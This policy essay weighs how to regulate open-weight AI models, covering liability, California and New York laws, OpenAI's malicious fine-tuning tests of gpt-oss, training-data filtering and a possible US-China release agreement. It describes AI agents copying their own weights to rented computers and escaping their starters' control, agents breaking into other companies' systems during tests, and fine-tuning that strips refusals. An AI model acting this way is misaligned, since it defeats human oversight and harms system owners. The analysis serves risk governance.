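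A government can still require hospitals to install security updates, and it can make software companies liable for flaws they fail to repair. Those rules might prevent more attacks than any law on AI models, but hospitals would be paying to defend themselves against people the law can't punish.

Liability is least effective against engineered pathogens. Suppose an outbreak killed 100,000 people. At $10 million per death, roughly the value US agencies use to weigh the benefits of safety rules, the loss would be $1 trillion. A terrorist could pay almost none of it and might not expect to survive. Even a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of such an outbreak would have an expected cost of $100 million a year, so the state could reasonably spend a great deal on prevention.

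Governments could intervene at several points to prevent someone from using a model to create a disease, including when the model is released, when it runs on a cloud company's servers or when the person orders DNA. A country that lets the weights circulate can still require its own DNA suppliers to screen orders. But a disease can spread from a country whose suppliers don't screen them, so each country's safety again depends partly on the most lenient country.

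### When no identifiable person directs the agent

Laws on use are a weak protection against AI models that can spread by themselves, because these laws only work if someone is deploying the model. An AI agent that can carry out long tasks by itself, with access to the internet and some money, might rent computers, copy its own weights onto them and keep running after the person who started it has lost control. Ostrowski quotes a 2023 warning from Jan Leike, then a head of alignment at OpenAI, that people should collectively decide not to publish models able to "survive and spread on their own".

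In many cases, there will be a person who could be held responsible for what an AI agent does. Agents from OpenAI and Meta reached other companies' systems in 2026 during tests that people had set up. A court could ask whether those people had taken reasonable care, as it would if a company's experiment damaged a neighbour's property. A law could also make whoever starts an agent liable for all the damage it does, even if they were not negligent, and require insurance for agents with risky abilities.

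These rules would fail if nobody could find out who started the agent. Each copy might run on a machine rented under a false name or taken over from an innocent owner. Making the agent itself legally responsible would achieve little, because a court could compensate victims only with whatever money the agent held. It is unclear whether the threat of punishment would change the agent's behaviour. Cloud companies could shut down only the copies they recognised.

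Open weights make it harder to find the person responsible, because people can start an agent without an account that leads back to them.

### Harms that a national law can handle

National law can handle a harm if the person responsible is within its reach and punishment or compensation afterwards is good enough. Biased hiring, bad financial advice, misuse of customers' data and most sexual deepfakes made by people in the victim's country meet both conditions fairly well. They probably account for most cases where AI harms somebody. For these harms, a country doesn't need to control which weights are available, though it may need stronger powers over foreign websites than Italy had.

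Ransomware from abroad fails the test of reach, and a pandemic usually fails both tests. A government could try to extend its reach at home by searching private computers for forbidden uses of AI, but that would be far more intrusive than checking a few developers before release. It would also take away much of the freedom that makes rules on use attractive, and it still would not stop someone in another country from using the same model.

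## Should releasing weights be regulated more strictly than training them?

A government that would rather check developers than watch every user could regulate the release of a model's weights, or step in earlier, when a developer trains the model or starts to use it. Release should have the strictest rule where the danger is misuse by strangers, because no one can keep the model from spreading afterward. A release rule does not address stolen weights, or what companies and governments do with models they keep.

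| | Training | Internal use | Hosted access | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer reverse it? | Yes, by deleting the weights | Mostly, by switching the model off | Mostly, by closing accounts or withdrawing the model | No |
| What can regulators see? | Large data centres and chip purchases, but not what the model will be able to do | Very little, unless the developer must report it | The service, and the developer's records if the law gives access | The publication, but not most later use |
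| Who is exposed? | Few people, unless someone steals the weights | Staff, and outsiders if the model or its owner harms them | Customers and the people they affect | People in every country |
| Can one state control it? | Yes, on its own territory | Yes, where the developer works | Largely, if the developer is based there | Only before the first upload |

### Why release might need a stricter rule

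Training a model by itself harms almost nobody, and most models turn out not to be very dangerous. A rule that applies before release can rely on tests of the finished model, while one that applies before training has to rely on a guess about what the model will be able to do, usually based on the amount of computing.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai and Concordia AI published in November 2026, argues that developers should set lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. An evaluator can test a closed model with its filters and monitoring in place, but for an open-weight model has to consider what a skilled attacker could make it do after further training. The framework cites research in which larger models showed a bigger gap between their dangerous abilities with and without safeguards.

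A release also reaches people of every skill level at once. An ordinary user may be unable to remove a model's safeguards, but a professional team can do it once and upload the result for everyone.

### Why release might be the wrong place to focus

Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, someone can steal the weights even if the developer never intends to publish them. Suppose a company keeps a model for three years and thieves have a 5% chance of taking it each year. The chance of a theft is then 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If a thief keeps the weights secret, far fewer people get them than after a release, but those few might include a hostile government.

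A model can also cause harm when its developer only uses it internally. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an evaluation, which didn't require publishing any weights. A company could use a model to take over a market, or a government could use one to watch its citizens.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers government misuse the greater danger. In a post for Anthropic on 27 July 2026, he wrote that the most dangerous model may be one that developers train in secret and give only to the Chinese military and security services. A rule on release would not affect such a model. He would end sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which would limit the models Chinese developers can train, whether or not they release them.

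Training a frontier model is easier to detect than an upload because it occupies a large data centre for weeks or months, whereas one employee with a copy of the weights can publish them in hours. Governments can use a developer's hardware to decide whether to examine it, but they can't tell from outside the data centre which abilities a model is gaining. They need tests to decide whether the model is too dangerous to publish.

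### Where California and New York draw the line

Three American bills show how lawmakers have divided duties between training and release.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | California | California | New York |
| Status in early December 2026 | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Main threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100 million | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
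| Main duty at release | Don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a transparency report | Publish a transparency report |

SB 1047 was the strictest of the three at both stages. Before training began, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol, according to Foley & Lardner (2024). The bill would also have barred the developer from making a model available if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Foley & Lardner noted that the July 2024 version didn't mention private use. The version the legislature passed would also have barred developers from using such a model themselves, except to train or test it.

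The bill's shutdown duty alarmed developers of open-weight models, who can't switch off other people's copies. But the duty covered only models that the developer controlled, according to an analysis for a California Assembly committee. The bill's treatment of altered copies was a bigger problem for these developers. Someone who spent less than $10 million on computing to fine-tune a published model would have had no duties under the bill, while the original developer would have had to consider the risk from the altered version. Publishing weights would therefore have been harder to justify than selling hosted access to the same model.

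Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and asked a group of experts to study the subject. The California Governor's Office (2025) presented SB 53 as a response to their report's recommendations.

SB 53 does not distinguish between hosted access and open release. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a model available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A company that publishes weights therefore has the same reporting duty as one that opens a chatbot to the public, although only the second company can later withdraw its model.

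In some respects SB 53 is stricter for developers that keep their weights private. Large developers must explain how they secure unreleased weights against theft. They must also assess the risk of catastrophe from internal use and normally send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months. The security duty ends when a developer publishes the weights, and the law adds no special duty for open release.

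The law is stricter about comparisons with other models. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that people can already find in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore can't dismiss its model's answers about weapons by pointing out that DeepSeek's model gives the same ones. This partly prevents one release from making the next easier to justify.

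New York's RAISE Act originally applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought it closer to California's SB 53.

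New York's amended RAISE Act uses California's $500 million revenue threshold to define a large developer. It also cuts the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so that a developer's first violation can cost it up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write detailed rules, so New York could still diverge from California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) gives the starting date as 1 January 2027.

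SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, could have forbidden a dangerous release. SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure instead. A state can fine a developer for publishing a false report, but an honest report that a model is dangerous doesn't stop its release.

### What OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss could establish

A rule that forbids dangerous releases works only as well as the tests used to identify them. The most detailed public example of such testing is OpenAI's study of its open-weight model gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Before the release, the researchers tried to fine-tune the model as an attacker would afterwards, which they call malicious fine-tuning.

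OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with good engineers, specialised data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for answering harmful requests until it almost never refused, which did not damage its other abilities. They then trained one version in biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

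The biology version improved considerably, mostly because it stopped refusing and could browse the web. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On OpenAI's own four biology tests, it scored one point higher than the company's closed o3 model on one and lower on the other three. In four more tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 with browsing.

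The hacking version hardly improved. Its slightly higher score on professional-level puzzles could have been due to chance. No model, including o3, completed an attack on any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones, which would be hard to do unnoticed on a live system.

These results helped OpenAI decide to publish gpt-oss, and they were much better evidence than a test of whether the unmodified model refuses harmful requests. A regulator could require the same procedure from any large developer. The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstated the risk that gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same malicious training.

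Other choices could have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. The training sets were small, and the researchers didn't try putting back the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also used o3 as the main closed comparison, although OpenAI was already treating its newer ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology. OpenAI also wanted to release the model it was testing.

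Even a perfect test measures a model's abilities only at the time of testing, because better tools and training methods can later make public weights more capable. A regulator also can't assume that the next open-weight model will be as harmless as the one tested. In 2025 gpt-oss couldn't complete the simulated attacks, but by July 2026 Kimi K3 could occasionally complete a more demanding one.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes a blunter objection from the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That seems right, and it matters more for weights than for hosted access, because the developer of a closed model can still add a filter if a test misses something. Without proof of safety, a regulator has to decide how much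 doubt to accept, and it should probably accept less for releasing weights than for hosting a model.

### Can filtering make weights safer to publish?

The most promising safeguard for open weights is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, because an attacker then has to teach the model that material from scratch.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. A simple program flagged documents containing at least two terms connected to biological threats. One version of the filter removed all of these, about 8% of the total. In another, a small AI model reviewed the flagged documents during the final stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering increased the computation required by less than 1%, and the researchers saw no loss of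 unrelated abilities.

The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The models trained on filtered data resisted for up to 10,000 training steps. Attackers usually need only a few hundred steps to undo safeguards that a developer adds after training.

However, the attack took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip per hour, so a determined attacker could continue for much longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to get than computing time. The research dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, even though the dataset contained only fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge.

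An attacker can also give the model the missing information. When the researchers included a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions about biological threats. Another technique, which scrambles how a model processes dangerous topics, blocked this, but no defence worked when the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. People who already have the right documents may not need much help from a model, though a strong one could still help them combine and apply the information.

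Newer work suggests that developers can go further. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and repeatedly adjusted the model during training to make it worse at predicting such text. To bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. Their model had one billion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2,800 times as many.

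It isn't clear whether filtering works as well for frontier models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* asks whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering, and whether they could work out dangerous knowledge from harmless material. OpenAI roughly halved the data from several biology sources for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as a similar model without that reduction, perhaps because halving the data wasn't enough.

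Filtering works best for specialised knowledge that appears in few documents. It does not reliably stop a model from being abusive or willing to help with harmful requests, because those tendencies don't depend on particular facts. Hacking knowledge is also difficult to filter, since defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Moonshot filtered out material on cyberattacks, which lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score by only about a tenth.

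*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a company with a closed model could offer a filtered version to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. An open-weight developer could similarly publish the filtered weights and keep the full version on its own servers. Training two frontier models would be expensive, so researchers are also trying to confine dangerous abilities to separate parts of a model that the developer can leave out of the release. They have shown this only at small scale.

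All these methods make it harder to separate rules on training from rules on release. A regulator that first sees a model a month before publication can reject it, but by then it is too late to ask for filtered training data. If the government announces a strict release rule before training starts, developers can filter their data to meet it, so the rule would also affect training.

### Proposals for tiered release

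Özcan and colleagues propose making openness depend on how well a developer has demonstrated that a model is safe. Most models could stay freely downloadable. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but was scientifically useful, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as medical researchers apply for data from the UK Biobank. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the files. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may be too dangerous for any of these tiers, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

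They want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and tests with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Sandboxes fit this plan better than restricted downloads. Once a hundred laboratories have the weights, any of them can leak the files, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. Researchers can trace and punish misuse of medical data to some extent, but a leaked model would be available to everyone permanently.

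The framework from Z.ai and Concordia AI sorts models into three zones. A developer can fully release a green-zone model immediately, but only if the risk would still be acceptable after someone removed its safeguards. The developer of a yellow-zone model needs to release it in stages, restrict it to vetted users or provide hosted access while continuing to evaluate it. The developer of a red-zone model suspends the release.

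The developer assigns a model to a zone by considering where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could withstand the harm. The framework has no formula for combining these factors, so the developer makes an overall judgement. This allows for differences between kinds of risk, but two honest developers could put the same model in different zones, and a developer that badly wants to publish could persuade itself that release is acceptable.

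The last of those considerations is especially hard to apply to open weights. Under the framework, a release may be acceptable in a society with good cyber defences and DNA screening but too dangerous in one without them. A developer can't publish weights only for the well-prepared societies. If a harm can cross borders, the developer should arguably judge the release by the least prepared societies, which would put many more models in the yellow or red zone.

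The framework also leaves out the risk that people lose control of a model, because its creators found no substantial evidence that open release makes this worse. That is a reasonable reading of limited evidence, but the developer of a closed model can at least shut down the copies on its own machines.

### Amodei's position and the reply from supporters of open release

Amodei wrote his July post after critics accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business. He called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also opposed barring American companies from using Chinese models, since the criminals and terrorists who might misuse them are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such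 as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

He also disagreed with parts of the July industry letter, which NVIDIA and dozens of other companies had signed. He doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology, where he expected defence to take years. He wanted tests to settle whether open models are riskier, and said the testing would be effective only if China took part.

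The same test could still be much harder for an open-weight model to pass. Suppose regulators ask whether a person without training could use a model to make a dangerous virus. A closed model might pass because filters block the relevant requests, but an equally capable open-weight model would have to pass with no filters and its refusals removed. A rule that applies the same test to both could therefore keep the most capable open-weight models off the market while their closed competitors stayed on sale.

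Regulating the release of weights more strictly than training would be justified if release is more dangerous, but it would also benefit Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, worry that safety rules could entrench the largest companies. Companies that profit from a rule shouldn't be the only ones to design its test or choose its threshold, though the risks they describe may still be real.

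The most serious objection to strict release rules is that they concentrate power. If a government restricts publication but not training, a few companies and governments control the strongest models. Everyone else must use weaker models or depend on a service that can be withdrawn. In June 2026, for example, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two models. The Z.ai and Concordia AI framework lists competition, access for poorer countries and giving more people a say in how AI is governed among the benefits of open weights.

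Open release is only a partial check on that power. A company with 100,000 chips can do far more with a model than a university that can barely run one copy, even if both have the same weights. Published models also do little to offset the advantage of a secret model that is a year ahead. But they let customers leave a supplier, researchers examine a model without its owner's permission, and smaller countries run public services without fear that a foreign government will order their access cut off.

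For ordinary models, these benefits probably outweigh the small added risk of release. If a model could help a novice start a pandemic, wider ownership would protect people from a powerful company but expose them to anyone who wanted to use the model as a weapon. A strict release rule is easier to defend for such a model, but it leaves the owner with an ability that nobody else has, so rules on internal use would matter more. California's quarterly summaries would give officials some idea of how the largest developers use such models, but the public would learn little from them because developers submit them confidentially.

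## Could the countries able to release the strongest models agree on a common rule?

Only the United States and China would currently need to agree on a rule for releasing the strongest models. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on AI risks, but neither has offered to limit open releases, and China would give up more by doing so. A narrow rule for models that could help someone cause a pandemic looks more achievable than a general one.

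### How many governments would have to agree?

A country matters to an agreement on a common release rule if a developer there can train a near-frontier model and wants to publish it. For now that means China and the United States, since the French and Emirati developers that publish models are well behind. The United Kingdom would also matter if Google DeepMind began publishing its best models.

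Bargaining is easier with fewer countries because there are fewer relationships to manage. Two governments have one, four have six and ten have 45. If there are only two, each also knows that releasing its own model would defeat the agreement, so neither can rely on the other alone to hold back.

The number of countries able to release the strongest models will probably grow. If training a model to a certain level costs $400 million today and the cost halves every year, it would cost $50 million in three years, which many more companies and governments could afford. Distillation could make this happen sooner. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Many concern data or computing, but some train models.

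How quickly more countries would need to join the agreement depends on which models the rule covers. A rule about the world's best models would continue to affect few countries, because few can train them. But a rule about models that can help someone make a virus would affect more countries every year, because training such a model keeps getting cheaper.

Kimi K3.1 Pro would stay available under any agreement, and the best open-weight model would improve again once a developer elsewhere overtook it.

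### Why China would want something in return

A simple example shows when a country would hold back a model without being paid to. Suppose a dangerous model does 10 units of harm to each country once it is public, whoever published it. A country that publishes it also gains users and influence, worth either 6 or 12 units. The table shows that country's result in each case.

| The country's choice | If the other country holds back | If the other country publishes |
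|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Publish, with a gain of 6 | −4 | −4 |
| Publish, with a gain of 12 | 2 | 2 |

A country that gains 6 is best off holding back if it trusts the other to do the same, but one that gains 12 is better off publishing no matter what the other does.

China is closer to the second case, because its developers use open release to make up for a shortage of chips and foreign customers' distrust, while American companies can earn money from closed models. If the United States gains 6 units from publishing and China gains 12, both will publish without a deal, leaving the United States at −4 and China at 2. China would want more than 2 units to hold back, and the United States would pay up to 4 to avoid the harm, so a payment of 3 would leave both better off.

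The deal fails if China is less worried. If China expected a harm of 5 instead of 10, it would gain 7 by publishing, which is more than the United States would pay. Webster gives a reason Chinese officials might be less worried. Chinese experts told him that American companies, which are ahead, will probably encounter any extraordinary danger first. China could then watch what happens and block its own releases if necessary, so it has little reason to make concessions for an agreement now.

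### Could hosted access or chips be the payment?

The United States could promise Chinese companies hosted access to its best closed models. This would replace some of the abilities that China would give up, but the United States could withdraw that access at any time, as it did for all foreigners in June 2026. Chinese developers could also use the access for distillation, which American officials are trying to stop.

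China would value chips more, and getting them would weaken one of the main motives for open release. But more chips would also help China train stronger models for its military, so the United States is least willing to offer this concession, even though it would work best.

American policy has recently moved the other way. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few while they tried to develop their own. If so, offering more H200s would not secure much restraint from China.

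Either kind of compensation would have to continue for years. If the United States delivered all the chips at the start, China could take them and then publish its models. With regular deliveries, the United States could respond to a breach by stopping them, and China could respond by publishing the models it had held back, though that threat would weaken as the models aged.

### Why the agreement has to work before the upload

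If countries agreed to restrict open release, everyone would notice a forbidden release within hours, whereas cheating on most arms agreements is hard to detect. But nobody could undo the release, and penalties such as sanctions could at most deter the next one.

It might also be unclear who was responsible for a release. Researchers could probably tell which company had trained an anonymously uploaded model, but not whether the company had published it, an employee had leaked it or a hacker had stolen it. An agreement would therefore need rules on securing weights as well as publishing them.

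In *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (The Wire China, 2026), Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argue that open-weight models suit cooperation between rivals. Anyone can download one and check whether it meets a standard, so neither country has to take the other's word for it. They suggest starting with a technical working group instead of a treaty, then moving on to shared standards for high-risk models.

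Their argument works well for a rule about how developers prepare models. If both countries required developers to filter dangerous biology out of the training data, American researchers could test each Chinese release and complain before the next one. The argument works badly for a ban on a particular model, because outsiders can check the weights only after the release that the ban was supposed to prevent.

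A ban needs one of three earlier steps, or a combination of them:

| Step | What each government would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Tell the other which large models its developers plan to publish | The other learns the date but not the danger |
| Joint review | Let the other's experts test a model before release | Testers need access without the usual filters, which could expose trade secrets |
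| Control of hardware | Report long training runs in large data centres | Publishing a finished model needs hardly any hardware |

China's draft export rules would give its government a register of large models due for release. The United States has no federal equivalent, so it has no register to exchange with China. Reviewing models would need less preparation than exchanging registers, because both countries already test open models. Loke and Casper note that a think tank linked to the Chinese government assessed 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out.

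Those institutes had no power to stop Moonshot. For a joint review to do more than give warning, the two governments would have to decide in advance what result blocks a release and who judges it. Neither is likely to give the other a veto over its companies. Each could instead promise to delay a release for, say, thirty days if the other objected, which would at least give defenders time to prepare.

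### What the two governments have agreed

According to Loke and Casper, US media reported that the misuse of open-source tools by criminals and other non-state actors was on the agenda for the Beijing summit in May 2026, but neither government confirmed this. Four months later, when President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the US and China agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. In the passages of their announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments describe the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on "risks and benefits", and neither mentions open weights.

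In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to raise through the US-China channel. The Chinese commentator 王智远 (2026) reports in *中美AI具体谈了什么？* that the two sides still disagreed on who decides what counts as a serious national security threat. 王智远 also reports that the US trade representative kept chip export controls off the agenda, which removed the most obvious concession the US could offer in return for Chinese restraint.

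The channel could still help after a release. If Chinese officials discovered that a published model could be used to attack power stations, they could warn the United States before criminals found out.

In the most relevant official statement, Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would be a first step towards a common rule, because governments can't agree on a danger threshold if they measure danger differently. But exchanging methods doesn't commit either country to act on the results, and President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

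When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne reports no agreement on releases. Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which suggests he was relying more on staying ahead than on persuading China to hold back.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

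China has put more diplomatic effort into the World AI Cooperation Organization, which promotes open models. The organisation had grown from 29 members to 37 by August 2026, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. China is the only member with a notable publisher of weights, as the United States, France and the United Arab Emirates do not belong.

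*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) states that the organisation will promote the development of AI "in a beneficial, safe and fair direction". Under the founding agreement, its functions include coordinating rules and technical standards, and it should also "encourage joint efforts to develop an open-source ecosystem" (Magliveras, 2026).

The organisation's council could adopt a position on dangerous releases by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. But most members want access to models they can't train themselves, so they have little reason to vote for limits. Cheung and Wang compare the organisation with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade earlier to provide development finance. Through the new organisation, China mainly provides models.

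### What the Wassenaar Arrangement leaves out

Governments already coordinate export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996. Its 42 member countries agree by consensus on lists of weapons and of goods and software with both civilian and military uses. The arrangement is not a treaty, and each member writes the lists into its own laws and decides for itself whether to grant each licence.

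The lists exempt software "in the public domain", in almost the same words as the American exemption for published software. Adding model weights to the lists would therefore control private transfers but not open release. Members kept the lists' exemption even when they tightened the controls on commercial encryption products in December 1998.

Members of the arrangement could write an exception for weights, as the United States did for some encryption software. Russia would have to consent, because it is a member and any member can block a change. China and the United Arab Emirates are not members, so the new rule would not apply to them.

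The arrangement has also been slow to correct mistakes. In 2013 members added controls on tools for creating and operating software that breaks into computers. Security researchers complained that the wording could cover the ordinary exchange of information about flaws, and members didn't add exemptions for that work until 2017. That correction took about four years, while Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 100 days after K3.

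### The cost to countries that depend on open models

An agreement between the two main suppliers would affect many countries that had no part in it. Cheung and Wang note, for example, that Singapore's national AI programme built one of its models on Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore could keep using that version, but it might have to pay for hosted access to anything much better.

Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, which draws on a June 2026 workshop, found that many of these countries worry more about dependence on foreign suppliers than about pandemics or rogue AI. When the United States cut off access to Claude Fable 5, foreign governments mostly took it as proof that the US had a "kill switch". They would probably see a joint limit on open weights as two powerful countries agreeing to keep the best technology for themselves.

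Open weights don't make these countries fully independent either. Lawfare compares them with the subsidised telecom equipment that Chinese companies once supplied to developing countries. Ethiopia needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power over its network. Meinhardt and colleagues add that the Chinese government is not guaranteed to keep supporting open models. Countries that rely on future Chinese releases could therefore lose them even without an international agreement.

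The United States could offer these countries guaranteed access to frontier models in return for safety commitments. Stanford FSI doubts that many would trust such a promise, and points out that countries with nothing the United States wants would have little power to enforce it. Some countries might pool their money to train their own open models. In that case, a strict agreement between the United States and China would give countries outside it a reason to release open models themselves.

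A narrow rule would cause much less resentment. The two governments could allow most releases and block only the few most dangerous ones. A hospital or tax office doesn't need a model that can design a virus, and an older model is good enough for many public services.

### Could each country tighten its own rules instead?

Two governments can achieve the effect of a treaty without signing one if each restricts dangerous releases for its own reasons. In the example with gains of 6 units, each government only needs to be confident that the other will hold back. Public laws can provide some of that confidence. The US Congress could pass a rule that takes effect once China adopts a similar one, and repeal it if China changes course.

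Allies have recently aligned their rules on other technologies. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine made consensus in the Wassenaar Arrangement harder to reach, several members introduced similar controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment through their own laws. In September 2024 the United States began exempting exports to countries that had done so. But those governments already trusted each other, and they were restricting sales to rivals, not giving up a benefit of their own.

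Parallel rules offer no way to compensate a country for not publishing, so they would not persuade one that gains 12 units from publishing. They would also leave gaps wherever the two countries measured danger differently. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) warns that an open model that falls below a badly set threshold spreads worldwide. With two thresholds, a developer has to satisfy only its own government.

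So far, the two countries have tightened controls on chips and technology transfers much more than on open release. In August, Webster asked whether Chinese officials would accept the release of a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The following month, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which Anthropic's researchers judged able to build complete attacks on its own. Chinese officials apparently did not consider the model dangerous enough to block.

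Biology is a better candidate for parallel rules, because a pandemic would hurt both countries and neither gains much by publishing instructions for one. Webster thinks a demonstration, preferably in a laboratory, of a model helping to develop a new pathogen could persuade Chinese leaders to add controls. He also expects them to consider milder measures, such as filtering the training data, before prohibiting open release.
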